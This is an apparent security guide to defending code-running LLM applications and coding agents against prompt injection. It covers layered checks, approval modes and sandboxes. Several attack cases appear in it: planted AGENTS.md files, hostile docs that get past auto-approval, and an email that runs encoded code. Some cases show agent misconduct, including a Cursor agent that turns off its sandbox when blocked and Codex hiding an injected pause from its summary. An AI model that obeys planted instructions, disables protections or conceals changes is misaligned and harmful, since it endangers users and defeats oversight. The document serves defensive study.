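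Generated code can also run in the user's browser, with the user's access to the site, if an application inserts a model's reply into a web page as HTML. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian describe a demonstration of this on DeepSeek's chat service, where a script could read the token that kept the user logged in. *Shifting from Injection to Interaction* recommends encoding replies so that the browser displays any HTML as plain text. Encoding would break the sales assistant's interactive charts, which need HTML. For these charts, the application can take only numbers and labels from the model's program and build the page itself.

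Ready-made filters may not cover these cases. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian looked at the validators in Guardrails AI, a framework for adding checks to language-model applications, and found that most did not directly apply to the attacks in the study. The one exception they identified was a validator for SQL. They don't say how many validators they examined, so this finding doesn't measure the framework's coverage. Their own experiment tested requests to internal addresses, so their advice on SQL and web pages rests on earlier cases and reasoning.

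### What a filter needs

A filter should check the form of the code that will run. If the filter builds a syntax tree from a Python program, the application should run that same tree. If the filter splits a command into a program name and a list of arguments, the application should start the program directly with that list, because sending the original text to a shell would let the shell rewrite it. If the filter can't interpret part of the code, it should reject the whole program.

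As the PandasAI case showed, the allowlist should name individual functions and sit outside the process that runs the code. Someone should also review it whenever a library changes. Every route to the execution point needs the same filter, including test pages and administrators' tools.

Even a filter for a very small language needs limits on size and running time. Aqua Security gives the example of a Python function that reads only plain values, such as numbers and lists. It is much safer than one that runs code, but deeply nested input can still use up the server's memory.

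A test like NVIDIA's, which replaces the model's code with fixed hostile code, is worth repeating. Adversa recommends running a set of hostile test commands on every new version and holding back any version that does worse than the last. As when testing a judge, the tests should also include many ordinary requests.

When a rule depends on what an output means or does, Amer and colleagues advise organisations not to promise that a system will never produce a forbidden output. They recommend stating an acceptable error rate for a particular use and kind of attacker, and naming who will review the mistakes. A blocklist can still be useful as an alarm, since an obviously forbidden operation in a program is a good reason to look at the account that requested it.

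A filter should never be the only barrier between general-purpose code and a machine that holds passwords or other people's data. It also can't replace the database's own permissions or confirm that a program's results are correct. For example, a program that leaves one region's refunds out of a sales chart uses only permitted operations, so the filter will let it run.

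## What changes when the hostile text arrives in a file, web page or email?

Indirect injection doesn't have to get past a judge model that checks the user's message, because an honest user's message contains nothing hostile. In the sales assistant, the judge allows an employee's honest request for a chart, and a customer's hostile comment then reaches the model that writes the code.

Coding agents are especially exposed to this. A developer types "fix the failing test", and the agent may spend half an hour reading files, looking up error messages, installing packages and running commands. Most of what it reads enters the conversation after the judge has given its verdict. Running the model on the developer's own computer doesn't help, according to Brave's *Indirect Prompt Injection remains a fundamental security challenge for AI*, because local models have as much difficulty as cloud models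 separating instructions from data.

### Where strangers' text gets in

| Entry point | What the agent reads | Who may have written it |
|---|---|---|
| Repository files | Code, comments, documentation and project settings | Any contributor, or whoever supplied the copy |
| Dependencies | Outside packages that the project uses | The package's author, or someone who took over the author's account |
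| Instruction files | Standing instructions for agents | The project's maintainers, or any program that can write to the folder |
| Web pages | Manuals, forum answers and search results | The site's owner or its visitors |
| Connected mail | Messages, attachments and shared contacts | Anyone who knows the address |
| Tool replies | Logs, error reports and lists of bugs | Anyone whose activity the tool records |

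Even a project's settings can be dangerous, because Git, the standard tool for tracking changes to code, keeps some of its settings in the project folder. The Hacker News' *Malicious .git Configs Can Make Claude, Codex, Cursor, and Other AI Agents* (2026) reported eight flaws that let a project received from someone else run commands through seven coding agents. Four were still open when the article appeared in September.

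An agent can block hostile text from one source and act on it from another. NVIDIA's *From Assistant to Adversary* describes an example in Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. Cursor's guardrails blocked a command in an issue (a bug report or request on a project's page), but the agent installed a hostile package from a pull request (a proposed change to the project's code).

Web pages that a developer would normally trust can cause trouble too. Schneier (2026), in *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks*, quotes the researcher Alon Hertz as saying that agents take vendors' documentation as "ground truth" and that the people supervising them do the same. A supervisor may approve a bad installation because the documentation recommends it.

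The evidence on email is mixed. *Control at Stake* (2025) tested 1,404 email agents, built from 14 frameworks and 12 language models, and reports that its attacks took over every one, after an average of about two attempts. But when a programmer invited readers of the discussion site Hacker News to hijack an email agent running Claude Opus 4.6, nobody managed it. The organiser, in *What happens when you put an AI agent's email on Hacker News*, thinks the strong model was probably the reason, but adds that most people sent single messages and that a patient attacker who could exchange 20 emails with the agent would be more dangerous. The two results are compatible, since a strong recent model may well resist casual attacks by email, but the challenge provides little evidence about persistent ones. Taking over an email agent also doesn't always let an attacker run code, since some agents can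 only read and send messages.

Hostile text in tool replies is easy to overlook because the replies come from the company's own systems. Infosecurity Magazine's *“Ghostjacking” Exploits AI Agents’ Trusted Access to Evade Firewall Controls* describes research by the security company Tenet on firewalls and monitoring services. A firewall can correctly block a hostile request and still log its text, which an agent later reads.

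### A warning that came after the code had run

Manus is an AI agent that can connect to a user's Gmail account. Researchers at Salt Labs sent an email with hidden instructions to an account that Manus was handling. TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email*, published in October 2026, reports that Manus flagged the instructions to the account's owner as malicious. But the researchers noticed that the agent had already begun to follow the instructions when a security mechanism interrupted it.

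They then tested what would happen if Manus did not recognise the instructions as malicious, and whether it would still warn the owner. After several failed attempts, they sent a small piece of JavaScript in an unusual encoding. Manus decoded the text, apparently to display it, but in a way that also ran the code on a server. It warned the owner only after the code had run. The code was a harmless test statement, and the flaw has since been fixed.

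Manus treated decoding the email as a way of reading it, but its decoding method could run whatever the email contained. The fix is to decode with a function that can only return text, and to treat the result as untrusted. The assumption that recognising an attack would stop it also proved wrong.

A check can reliably prevent an action only if the action has to wait for the check to finish. Suppose the sales assistant's judge needs two seconds to review a program that takes a tenth of a second to run. If the application starts both at once to save time, even a judge that detects every attack may return "block" only after the program has copied the customer table to another machine.

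A check can reasonably run while the model is still writing, because the text can't do anything yet. The application has to wait for the check to finish before it runs a program, sends a message or changes a file. The shopping agent that paid after its judge timed out failed at this point.

A late warning still lets the owner disconnect the agent and change passwords, but it can't bring back data that has already left the system.

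### Instruction files that someone else wrote

Many coding agents look in a project folder for a file of standing instructions, often called AGENTS.md. It might specify how to run the tests or which code style to use. Prompt Security's *when your repo starts talking* notes that the specification for these files has no security model and does not separate documentation from privileged instructions. The design assumes that whoever wrote the file was entitled to direct the agent.

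NVIDIA's AI red team tested that assumption on Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, with a small program that printed a greeting and used an outside library the team had made hostile. When the library ran in Codex's environment, it wrote a new instruction file. The developer had asked only for a different greeting, but the agent followed the file and added a five-minute pause to the program. It also added a comment with an instruction for AI summarisers not to mention the pause, and the pull request summary left it out. The agent's internet access was off throughout, but the attack didn't need it.

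This attacker starts with more access than the one assumed so far, since they have already compromised a library that the project installs. According to NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, OpenAI concluded in August 2025 that the attack did not significantly raise the risk beyond that of any compromised dependency, and it planned no changes. NVIDIA calls this a fair assessment.

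It is fair about the first break-in, but the instruction file gives the attacker something extra. Removing a hostile library normally ends the problem. Here, the agent put the change into the project's own code, where it would remain after the library was gone. A developer would see the pause in the full list of changes but not in the summary.

NVIDIA recommends pinning every dependency to an exact version, scanning packages before use, limiting which files agents can write, and raising an alert when an instruction file changes. It also suggests using dedicated security agents to review pull requests, but this needs caution because a reviewing agent would read the same hostile comments that influenced the summary.

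Attackers may also be able to place an instruction file without compromising a library. In October 2026, the company Forever Security reported finding a hostile one in the Downloads folder of a customer's computer. A website can save a file there without the user's approval, and operating systems don't warn users about plain text files as they do about programs. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* (2026) reports that Codex ran the package named in the file in more than 90% of Forever's tests. Codex also changed settings that applied to every later session on that computer, so deleting the file would not have undone the damage.

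Forever attacked Claude Code with a different file, which redirected the agent's traffic and exposed the user's login token about half the time. The researchers describe Claude as much harder to fool, but the attacks differed, so the two success rates can't be used to compare the products directly. The weakness remains open. Forever's researchers say there is "nothing here for OpenAI or Anthropic to patch", because an agent that obeys the instruction file in its folder is working as intended.

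### Who decides that a folder is safe?

Many coding tools ask the user to confirm that they trust a project's folder before following its instructions. This is one of several forms of approval that agents use. They differ in when a person or model makes the decision and what information is available at the time.

| Form of approval | When the decision is made | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted folder | Once, when the user opens the folder | Hostile files already there, or ones that arrive later |
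| Preapproved command | In advance, for every use of the command | Options that make the command do something else |
| Approval per command | Just before each command runs | Anything the person doesn't read or can't see |
| Automatic approval by a model | Just before each command runs | Hostile code that looks like part of the task |

Vendors treat trust in a folder as the user's decision. Forever found flaws in the browsers built into five coding assistants, and the flaws in Codex and Microsoft's VS Code editor were still unfixed on 29 October. Help Net Security's *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex* reports that Anthropic and Microsoft declined Forever's reports because the user would already have accepted a trust prompt. There is a reasonable case for this, because the vendor can't know whether a folder came from a colleague or a stranger, and developers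 need tools that can run the code they are working on.

Gal Weizman, one of Forever's researchers, replied that an assistant is unusable in a project the user hasn't trusted, "so everyone just hits 'Trust'". He says the prompt therefore gives no protection. That may be too strong, since a cautious developer can still decline, and Forever did not publish how often people do. But its data shows that about half of its customers run a coding agent in the Downloads folder, which is risky to trust because it holds files from all over the web.

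The vendors' position also seems less settled than their refusals suggest. Anthropic declined a report that Forever filed on 23 July, but accepted as valid a report that another company, Noma Security, filed the next day.

The Downloads case shows a weakness in the trust prompt even when users take it seriously. Codex follows instruction files only in trusted folders, and Downloads counts as trusted once the user has worked there. The user may therefore have approved the folder weeks before the hostile file arrives. Unlike the check in the Manus case, which came too late to stop the action, this one comes too early to cover what the agent will read. A tool could ask again whenever an instruction file appears or changes, and show the new text so that the user can make an informed decision.

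### Commands that need no question

Asking for approval of every command would make an agent very slow, so developers usually let some commands run without it. For example, they allow a search command because searching for a word in a file is harmless.

The security consultancy Trail of Bits got past this arrangement in three unnamed popular agents. Its *Prompt injection to RCE in AI agents* (2025) explains that the agents approved commands without adequately checking their arguments, the extra words that tell a command what to do. Many ordinary commands accept arguments that make them write files or start other programs.

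One agent allowed a test-running command that could also start a program outside the approved list. Another blocked several well-known dangerous options, but the researchers combined two other approved commands to create a file and run it. The third gave the model a separate function for each task instead of direct access to commands. However, its file-search function put the model's search term straight into a command, which could interpret the term as an option.

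Each attack needed only one message. The researchers typed the messages themselves, but they say the same text works in a code comment, an instruction file or a log. An honest developer could therefore trigger an attack by asking the agent to look at a project that contains the text, and no approval prompt would appear.

The third agent's flaw has a simple repair. Many commands accept two dashes as a sign that no more options follow:

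`["rg", "-F", "--", search_term, "."]`

This searches the current folder for whatever `search_term` contains, even if the term looks like an option. Trail of Bits prefers such task-specific functions to a list of approved commands, because the developer can check the input in one place. It considers a list without a sandbox fundamentally flawed, since common commands have too many options to filter them all. It mainly recommends isolating the agent from the host machine. Its second choice is carefully written functions, and its third is a very short list of approved commands.

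### When a model gives the approval

Newer coding agents can also use a model to approve their commands. In Claude Code's auto mode and Codex's auto-review mode, a classifier allows actions that seem safe. These modes let a developer start a long task and leave, and the vendors present them as safer than removing approvals.

On 8 July 2026, Heidy Khlaaf and Boyan Milanov of the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, published an attack on both modes. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic and OpenAI Security Tools Could Fuel Cyber-Attacks* describes the setting, in which a developer asks an agent to check someone else's code for security problems. Both vendors promote this use.

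The researchers took a copy of geopy, an open-source Python library, and added a hostile program that looked like a security checker. The project's documentation recommended running it. The agents read the documentation, treated the checker as part of the review, and ran it without asking the user. According to the AI Now Institute, the attack worked in Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8, and in Codex with GPT-5.5. The researchers had designed it for Sonnet 4.6 and did not need to change it for the other models.

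The attack used ordinary documentation and no special settings, so distrusting instruction files would not have stopped it. The approval system treated a command as safe if it fit the task and came with a plausible explanation, but in a security review that explanation comes from the project under review.

In some runs, Sonnet 5 found that the added files were not part of the original library, and Opus 4.8 found that the program did not match the source code supplied with it. Both ran the program anyway. Unlike the warning in Manus, these doubts came in time, but nothing in the system required the agent to stop. During a review, an application could enforce a simple rule against running any program missing from the library's official version.

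The institute reports repeated success but no success rate, so the attack can work, but how often is unknown. Claude Code did detect and stop an undisguised injection in another open-source project, where the maintainer had added an instruction telling agents to delete the project's tests and code. But when the researchers asked Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 directly whether geopy contained prompt injections, neither found any. Asking the same model a separate question is a weak safeguard against text written to look normal to it.

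The institute doubts that returning the decision to a person instead would help much. It cites research on automation bias, the tendency to accept what a machine suggests, and uses Anthropic's term "prompt fatigue" for the loss of attention after many approval requests. The studies it cites are indirect evidence because they are not about approving agents' commands, but they fit Adversa AI's observation that frequent prompts lead developers to switch on automatic approval.

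The institute therefore advises against letting any agent read untrusted data while it can run arbitrary code or reach security-critical systems. This would prevent the attack, but a reviewing agent that can't run code will miss problems that appear only when a program runs. For many teams, a more practical rule would be to let the agent read the code freely but run it only on a separate machine that holds no credentials. The institute warns that attackers may also escape sandboxes, although its demonstration did not attempt this.

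### Labels, protected files and fewer questions

An application should record where each piece of text came from and keep that label when the agent copies, decodes or summarises the text, so that a summary of a stranger's email is still labelled as the stranger's. OpenClaw, an agent that people run on their own machines, passed shared contacts and similar message content to its model without marking them as untrusted. Bansal's *Prompt Injection via vCards and Email Enables RCE and Data Exfiltration* reports that this let attackers run code, and that version 2026.4.23 fixed it. Trail of Bits found a similar problem when it tested Perplexity's Comet browser before launch. *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet* (2026) describes four ways to extract private information from Gmail, and attributes them to the assistant's failure to treat external content as untrusted.

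A model can ignore a label, so the application should enforce its own rules based on the labels. For instance, once the sales assistant has read a comment from outside the company, the application could require a person's approval before the assistant sends anything out.

The application should also use a judge to check each tool result before the model reads it, though the judge may miss some attacks. If the agent decodes the result, the application should check the decoded text too. It should also check the action that follows, because harmless-looking documentation can lead to a harmful command, as in the AI Now case.

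Instruction files deserve the same protection as program code. The agent should load only a version that someone has reviewed, and neither the agent nor a dependency should be able to change it. The same applies to the agent's settings, including the list of servers it connects to and the address of its model. Forever advises developers not to start agents in the Downloads folder and to read any instruction file they didn't write. Anyone who finds a planted file should replace their login token, and treat the computer as compromised if the hostile package was installed.

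An approval request should show the exact action, as in "Send `north_totals.csv` to `orders@supplier.example`? The assistant proposed this after reading an email from outside the company." A generic request such as "Allow the assistant to continue?" gives the employee almost no information. The application should build the text from the action that will run, because an injected instruction could influence the model's description. Tracebit found that a misleading display in Google's Gemini CLI helped hostile commands run unseen while a user was only inspecting code.

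Cursor's built-in browser had a related flaw, which the company fixed on 1 October 2026. A web page showed the developer a harmless-looking "Start setup" button but gave the agent a hidden command. The agent asked to run the command, which the developer could approve with one press of Enter. When Cursor's sandbox blocked the command, the agent turned the sandbox off and tried again. Approval to run a command should never include permission to remove a protection, and the agent shouldn't be able to turn off the sandbox.

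People also need time to read the requests. If an agent asks 100 times a day and each request takes ten seconds to read properly, the developer would spend about 17 minutes a day on them, spread over 100 interruptions, and few people will keep that up. The agent can usually read project files and run tests inside a sandbox without asking. The application can save its questions for actions such as installing a package, sending data out or changing an instruction file, which might come up only a few times a day. If nobody is there to answer, those actions should wait.

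## How much protection do several imperfect checks give together?

Several checks in a row usually let through fewer attacks than any one of them alone, but more than you would expect from multiplying their miss rates together. The difference depends on how often the checks miss the same attacks, and it grows when an attacker can study the checks and try again.

### The arithmetic

Suppose the sales assistant has three checks between a request and the interpreter: a judge model, the main model's refusals and a static filter. An attack runs only if it gets past all three, and the chance of that is:

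`P = m₁ × m₂ × m₃`

Here m₁ is the share of attacks that the judge misses, and m₂ is the share of those that the main model fails to refuse. The third factor is the share of attacks that the filter misses among those that got past both the judge and the model.

If three checks each miss 10% of attacks and their misses are unrelated, 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%, of attacks get past all three. But attacks that get past the first check may also be harder for the others to catch. If the second and third checks each miss half of the attacks that reach them, 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 2.5%, get through, which is 25 times as many. Someone who tested each check separately could find a 10% miss rate in both cases, so those tests would not reveal the difference.

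An attacker who can retry needs only one success. Over n independent attempts, the chance of at least one is `1 − (1 − P)ⁿ`.

| | One check | Three checks, the later two missing half of what reaches them | Three independent checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks that get through | 10% | 2.5% | 0.1% |
| Chance of a success in 100 attempts | almost 100% | 92% | 9.5% |
| Attempts needed for an even chance | 7 | 28 | 693 |

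Real attempts are rarely independent. An attacker who resends the same text to a deterministic judge gains nothing, and so succeeds less often than the formula predicts, while one who learns from each refusal succeeds more often. Limiting attempts per account helps against direct injection, but an attacker can make 100 attempts without an account by leaving hostile comments in 100 different places.

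Adding checks also blocks more legitimate requests. If each of the three wrongly blocks 2% of legitimate requests, independently of the others, together they block 1 − 0.98³, or about 5.9%. Out of 10,000 legitimate requests a day, that is nearly 590 blocked instead of the 200 a single check would block. The total is smaller when the checks wrongly block many of the same requests, so this kind of overlap helps, unlike overlap in the attacks they miss, which reduces the protection gained from extra checks.

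### Why checks miss the same attacks

For two checks that read the same input, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the exact share of attacks that both miss:

`p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))`

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two checks' miss rates, and ρ is the correlation between their misses. When both miss rates are 10%, the formula reduces to 0.01 + 0.09ρ. Then 1% gets through if the misses are unrelated (ρ = 0), and 10% gets through if they are identical (ρ = 1), which makes the second check useless. A correlation of about 0.44 gives 5%, as in the example where the second check missed half of what reached it.

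That example is realistic for two judges. In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) collected 1,119 actions that an agent might propose, including 560 that a check should block. Yang tested four judge models on these actions, along with a layer of 174 fixed rules that match patterns in an action's text.

| Pair of checks | Missed by each alone | Missed by both, if unrelated | Missed by both, as measured |
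|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and a judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| Two judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |

The second judge missed about half of the actions that the first had missed. The rules and the judge, however, failed almost independently of each other.

Two judges read the same text, have probably learned from much of the same training data, and may come from the same family of models. Some actions are also hard for any judge to assess, such as a command that looks like routine tidying but deletes the only backup. Yang could not determine how much of the overlap came from hard cases, with estimates ranging from 32% to 62% depending on the method. Choosing judges from different vendors, as is commonly advised, made no clear difference in the comparisons where Yang had reliable records of which model had answered.

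Checks are more likely to fail independently if they use different information or work in different ways. For the sales assistant, a second judge reading the same request would probably add less protection than a filter that reads the finished program. The database's permissions should add even more, because they depend on who is logged in, which the employee's request can't change.

A check's accuracy on its own is a poor guide to how much it adds to other checks. Yang gave the rule layer an extra set of rules for cloud services, which cut its misses by a fifth. But the combination of the rule layer and any three of the judges let through the same actions as before, because the judges already caught the actions the new rules caught.

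Independence alone isn't enough either. On a set of actions from areas that the standard rules weren't written for, such as cloud identities and software packages, the rule layer missed 52.9%. Yang also does not claim that rules and judges are independent, because the statistical tests planned to establish this did not succeed. Nobody in the study was trying to get past the checks. An attacker who knows the rules can write an action that none of them matches, which makes the rule layer's miss rate 100% for that attacker and means only the judge can catch the action.

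### Attackers who adapt

Developers often test a defence on a fixed collection of known attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) argues that this measures the wrong thing, because a real attacker adapts the attack to the defence. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 published defences, most of which had originally reported attack success rates near zero. Against most of the 12, the team's attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time.

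The automated attacks used a program that repeatedly proposed hostile texts, scored how close each came to succeeding, and used the best ones to produce the next batch. Two defences that help a model tell the user's request from untrusted text had let through as little as 1% of a standard set of attacks, but over 95% of the adapted attacks succeeded. Against a model trained to resist injected instructions, the success rate rose from 2% to 96%. Three of four separate detectors failed more than 90% of the time, and the fourth failed 71% of the time. The researchers also ran a competition with over 500 human participants. On a subset of tests used to compare people with the automated search, people collectively succeeded every time and the search succeeded 69% of the time.

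These attackers had plenty of computing power, and when they attacked detectors they could see the detector's confidence score, which a well-designed application would hide. The study tested whether each defence could be broken but did not measure how much effort that took. All 12 defences also depended on a trained model behaving as intended, so the results provide little evidence about fixed rules on what a user may do.

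Nasr and colleagues report that combining several guardrails did not stop their attacks, although they still consider detectors useful against unsophisticated ones. But their success rates come from attacking defences individually, and breaking each defence in a chain separately is easier than breaking the whole chain, because the filter may catch a text that fools the judge. Alotaibi and Ahmed therefore separate three questions: whether an attacker can get past each check with some text, whether the same text gets past both, and whether an attacker can find a text that gets past the assembled system. Only the last describes what an operator faces, and the answers to the first two do not predict it.

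Researchers put seven safeguards around two small, older models and attacked them with methods that adapted to each safeguard. The goal was to get harmful answers, not to run code. On the weaker model, attacks succeeded 74% of the time with no safeguard. A classifier that judged prompts and answers cut this to 3%, another safeguard cut it to 65%, and the remaining five made no measurable difference, so most of the protection came from the classifier.

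Even the classifier's strength depended on the attack method. A second method succeeded against it 19% of the time with a thirtieth of the search effort. Another safeguard, which looks for improbable wording, blocked every prompt from one kind of attack and none from another. An operator who had tested it with only the first kind would have thought it was perfect.

Adding up the results for single layers made the whole stack look better than it was. In every comparison precise enough to show a difference, more attacks got through than this method predicted. The stack also refused 83% of harmless prompts, compared with a predicted 60%. A rate of 83% is far too high for any real product, though ordinary office requests would probably be refused less often, because some of the harmless prompts were deliberate counterparts of harmful ones. Still, the researchers had set four of the safeguards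 to block only 1% of a collection of ordinary instructions, so a false-alarm rate measured on one kind of traffic can be badly wrong for another.

A chain of checks gives much less protection if the attacker can see which check blocked a request. Suppose an attack needs a separate piece of text for each of three checks, as NVIDIA's request had parts for different stages, and one piece in ten works. If the application returns the same error whichever check blocked the request, all three pieces have to work at once, which takes about 1,000 attempts on average. The attacker needs only about 30 if the error identifies the check, because each piece can be found separately. This assumes that the pieces don't interfere with each other, which they often will, but the difference is large enough that the application should never reveal which check blocked a request.

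### Attacks over several messages

In a conversation, an attacker can make several attempts and use the model's answers to adjust each new one. The networking company Cisco tested 15 commercial models from five developers, using 2,006 single prompts per model and a total of 6,986 conversational attacks. *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026) reports success rates from 2.19% to 64.91% for single prompts and from 7.89% to 88.30% for conversations. The table shows results for some of the models.

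| Model | Single prompt | Conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 23.98% | 43.47% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.15% | 88.30% |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% |
| Amazon Nova Micro | 64.91% | 30.85% |

GPT-5.4 looked nearly as safe as Claude Opus 4.5 on single prompts but failed more than twice as often in conversations. All three Amazon models did better in conversations, so conversation doesn't always favour the attacker, at least with the attacks Cisco chose. The single-prompt and conversation attacks were different, which may explain some of the change in each row.

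Cisco tested the models without the system prompts and filters of a finished product, and it chose difficult prompts, many about content such as hate speech. The percentages therefore don't estimate how often someone could make the sales assistant run hostile code, but they are good evidence that a single-prompt test can rank models in the wrong order. One setting halved the attack success rate in conversations with Grok, so an operator has to test the configuration that customers will use.

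### What Vassilev's proof establishes

The adaptive tests don't settle whether someone could eventually build a set of checks that nobody can get past. Vassilev's proof, which NIST publicised in June 2026, is supposed to rule this out. It extends Kurt Gödel's 1931 incompleteness theorem, which showed that no finite set of rules can prove every true statement in mathematics.

*Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) makes roughly the following argument. If prompts can be any length, there are infinitely many hostile ones, because adding a harmless sentence to a hostile prompt gives a new hostile prompt. For any number n, there are only finitely many programs of n bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt. The statement "no program of n bits or fewer outputs this prompt" is therefore true for infinitely many hostile prompts.

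Suppose a checker could verify a proof of that statement for one of them. We could then write a program that tries every hostile prompt with every possible proof until the checker accepts a proof, then outputs that prompt. The only part of this program that grows with n is the number n itself, which takes about log₂ n bits to write down. For a large enough n, the program is shorter than n bits, yet it outputs a prompt that no program that short can output. This contradiction means the checker can never verify the statement, even though it is true of infinitely many prompts.

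Vassilev concludes that some hostile prompts will evade any policy. This conclusion requires a further step, because the statement that the checker can't verify is about the length of programs, and a guardrail can decide whether to block a prompt without proving anything about the shortest program that would print it. A guardrail that blocks every prompt, for example, can't be evaded. The conclusion therefore needs at least one more condition, such as that the guardrail must let legitimate requests through. With that condition it is very plausible, and the adaptive tests support it, but it is less firmly proved than the word "theorem" suggests.

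Vassilev also gives a version for real models, which limit prompt length. This version assumes there are far fewer rules than possible hostile prompts, which is realistic because nobody could list every prompt that fits into a modern model.

*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) argues more simply that a finite list of forbidden programs always leaves some dangerous ones out, because there are infinitely many. This argument applies only to lists of individual programs, since a single rule can cover infinitely many programs, such as every program that mentions a certain function.

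The corresponding result from Amer and colleagues also applies to a chain of filters, because a chain that blocks whatever any of its filters blocks is itself a filter. Adding layers can reduce the number of mistakes but can't provide a guarantee that the result rules out.

None of these proofs shows how hard it is to find an attack that works, and Vassilev points out that the proof contains no method for finding one. An operator's security depends largely on whether the search takes ten attempts or more money than anyone would spend. In NIST's announcement, Vassilev compares such prompts to unknown flaws in conventional software, which have often taken a state's resources to find and use. He expects language to be harder to defend because there are so many ways to disguise a request.

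The proof also doesn't show that a prompt can defeat a sandbox. Vassilev counts network and system protections among the guardrails and told NIST that some prompt could defeat "any defensive infrastructure" around a model. But the theorem is about a checker that verifies statements about prompts, and a sandbox works without interpreting the prompt. If the machine running the sales assistant's code has no network connection, the code can't send the customer table over a network, however the request is worded. Sandboxes do have flaws, but finding them is an engineering problem that Gödel's theorem doesn't settle.

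### Testing the whole chain

Testers should work on a separate copy of the system with invented data and no real credentials. A harmless action, such as creating an empty file, is enough to show that an attack reached the point where code runs. Several different tests are necessary because each can miss a weakness that another reveals.

| Test | What the testers do | What they measure |
|---|---|---|
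| One layer alone | Remove the other layers and send hostile input straight to this one | The layer's own miss rate |
| Every layer on the same input | Let all the layers give a verdict, even after one has blocked | Whether later layers miss what earlier ones missed |
| The whole chain | Attack the system as deployed, with the layers in their normal order | What actually gets through |
| Repeated attempts | Let attackers revise their text after each failure | The chance of success within 10, 100 or 1,000 attempts |
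| Honest traffic | Replay a large sample of ordinary requests | The share wrongly blocked, by each layer and overall |

Testing a layer alone means giving it the worst input it could receive, as NVIDIA did when it tested PandasAI's filter with predetermined hostile code.

The second test gives the values of m₂ and m₃, which ordinary logs can't provide because requests stopped by one layer never reach the next. It still can't replace an attack on the whole chain, because one layer may change what the next receives, and Alotaibi and Ahmed note that the same safeguards in a different order form a different system.

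Testers making repeated attempts should know how every layer works, as Nasr and colleagues recommend for human testers. Nasr and colleagues also found that automated graders can make mistakes, so a person should check the apparent successes. For an application that runs code, a simpler measure is whether the test file exists. Failing to break the system is only weak evidence that it is secure, and the strength of that evidence depends on how hard the testers tried.

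Small tests are easy to overinterpret. If none of 300 independent attacks succeeds, the true success rate could still be as high as 1%, because a system with that rate would block all 300 about 5% of the time. At 1% per attempt, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Anyone who reports "no successful attacks" should therefore give the number of attempts, the kinds of attack and how much the attackers knew. Amer and colleagues similarly ask anyone offering an assurance to distinguish what they have proved from what they have measured and what they expect.

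The logs should record each layer's verdict on each request, the version of its rules or model, and any timeout or error. A verdict of "needs review" should have its own category. One of the judges in Yang's study returned this verdict for 47 of the 560 dangerous actions. Its miss rate was 1.4% if a person was there to stop those actions and 9.8% if not.

Logs should also show which model answered, because it may not be the one the operator requested. Yang requested one version of Claude and received another in 50 of 112 batches, and in 36 of those the only sign was a field recorded with each call. If a provider changes the judge in this way, any miss rate measured before the change was measured on a different model. The operator should repeat the tests after any such change, and after any change in the order of the layers.

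## What must the sandbox guarantee when every check has failed?

A sandbox has to limit the harm that an attacker's program can do while it runs. Its developers should assume that the judge, the model and the filter have all let hostile code through, then ask what that code could read, contact, use and leave behind. In the sales assistant, it might read other departments' tables, contact an outside server, use the company's passwords and leave a file that somebody opens later. NVIDIA's argument for isolating code instead of filtering it works only if the sandbox restricts all four.

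### Five places to run the program

A program opens a file or a network connection by making a system call, which is a request to the kernel, the core of the operating system. Sandboxes differ mainly in which kernel handles these calls and what else the code can communicate with.

| Where the code runs | What it shares with the host | Cost | What an escape requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the application's process | Memory, files, network access and passwords | None | Nothing, because the code already has the application's rights |
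| A separate process with system-call limits | The kernel, and any files and services the limits allow | Very low | A harmful use of something allowed, or a kernel flaw |
| A container | The kernel, and any folders or services the developer connects | Low | A flaw in the kernel or the container software, or a careless setting |
| A micro virtual machine (microVM) | The hardware, and any folders or services the developer connects | Higher, because each has its own kernel and memory | A flaw in the software that runs the microVM, or in something connected to it |
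| WebAssembly in the user's browser | The browser, and any functions the web page offers | A large first download, slower code and fewer libraries | A browser flaw, or a page function that allows too much |

The first row describes PandasAI's ordinary arrangement, where the only protection was the filter.

System-call limits add little overhead, but their strength depends on how the developer writes them. *The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, 2026) reports on several months of research into coding agents at Pillar Security. It criticises sandbox profiles that work as blocklists, which have the same weakness as blocklists in static filters, and recommends denying everything by default.

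Even a tightly restricted process can get around its limits by using a program with more rights. Many developers' computers run Docker's container service, and any program that can contact it can start containers with wide access to the machine. Pillar's researchers used this service to get around the sandboxes of Codex, Cursor and Google's Gemini CLI, which restricted the agent's process but still let it reach Docker. They list the flaw as fixed.

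Containers separate programs more thoroughly, but they still share the host's kernel. In January 2024, Snyk disclosed four flaws in widely used container software that could let code escape to the host. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Leaky Vessels Docker Vulnerabilities Found in Many Cloud Environments* reports that 60% of the organisations in one set of scans were exposed to the one in runC, the component that starts containers. At the time, nobody had detected attacks that used it.

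A microVM has its own kernel, so a flaw in that kernel gives an attacker control of the microVM but not of the host. Docker Sandboxes runs each coding agent in a microVM. According to Docker's *Isolation layers*, the agent can act as administrator inside it, because the protection comes from the microVM's boundary rather than from restrictions inside it.

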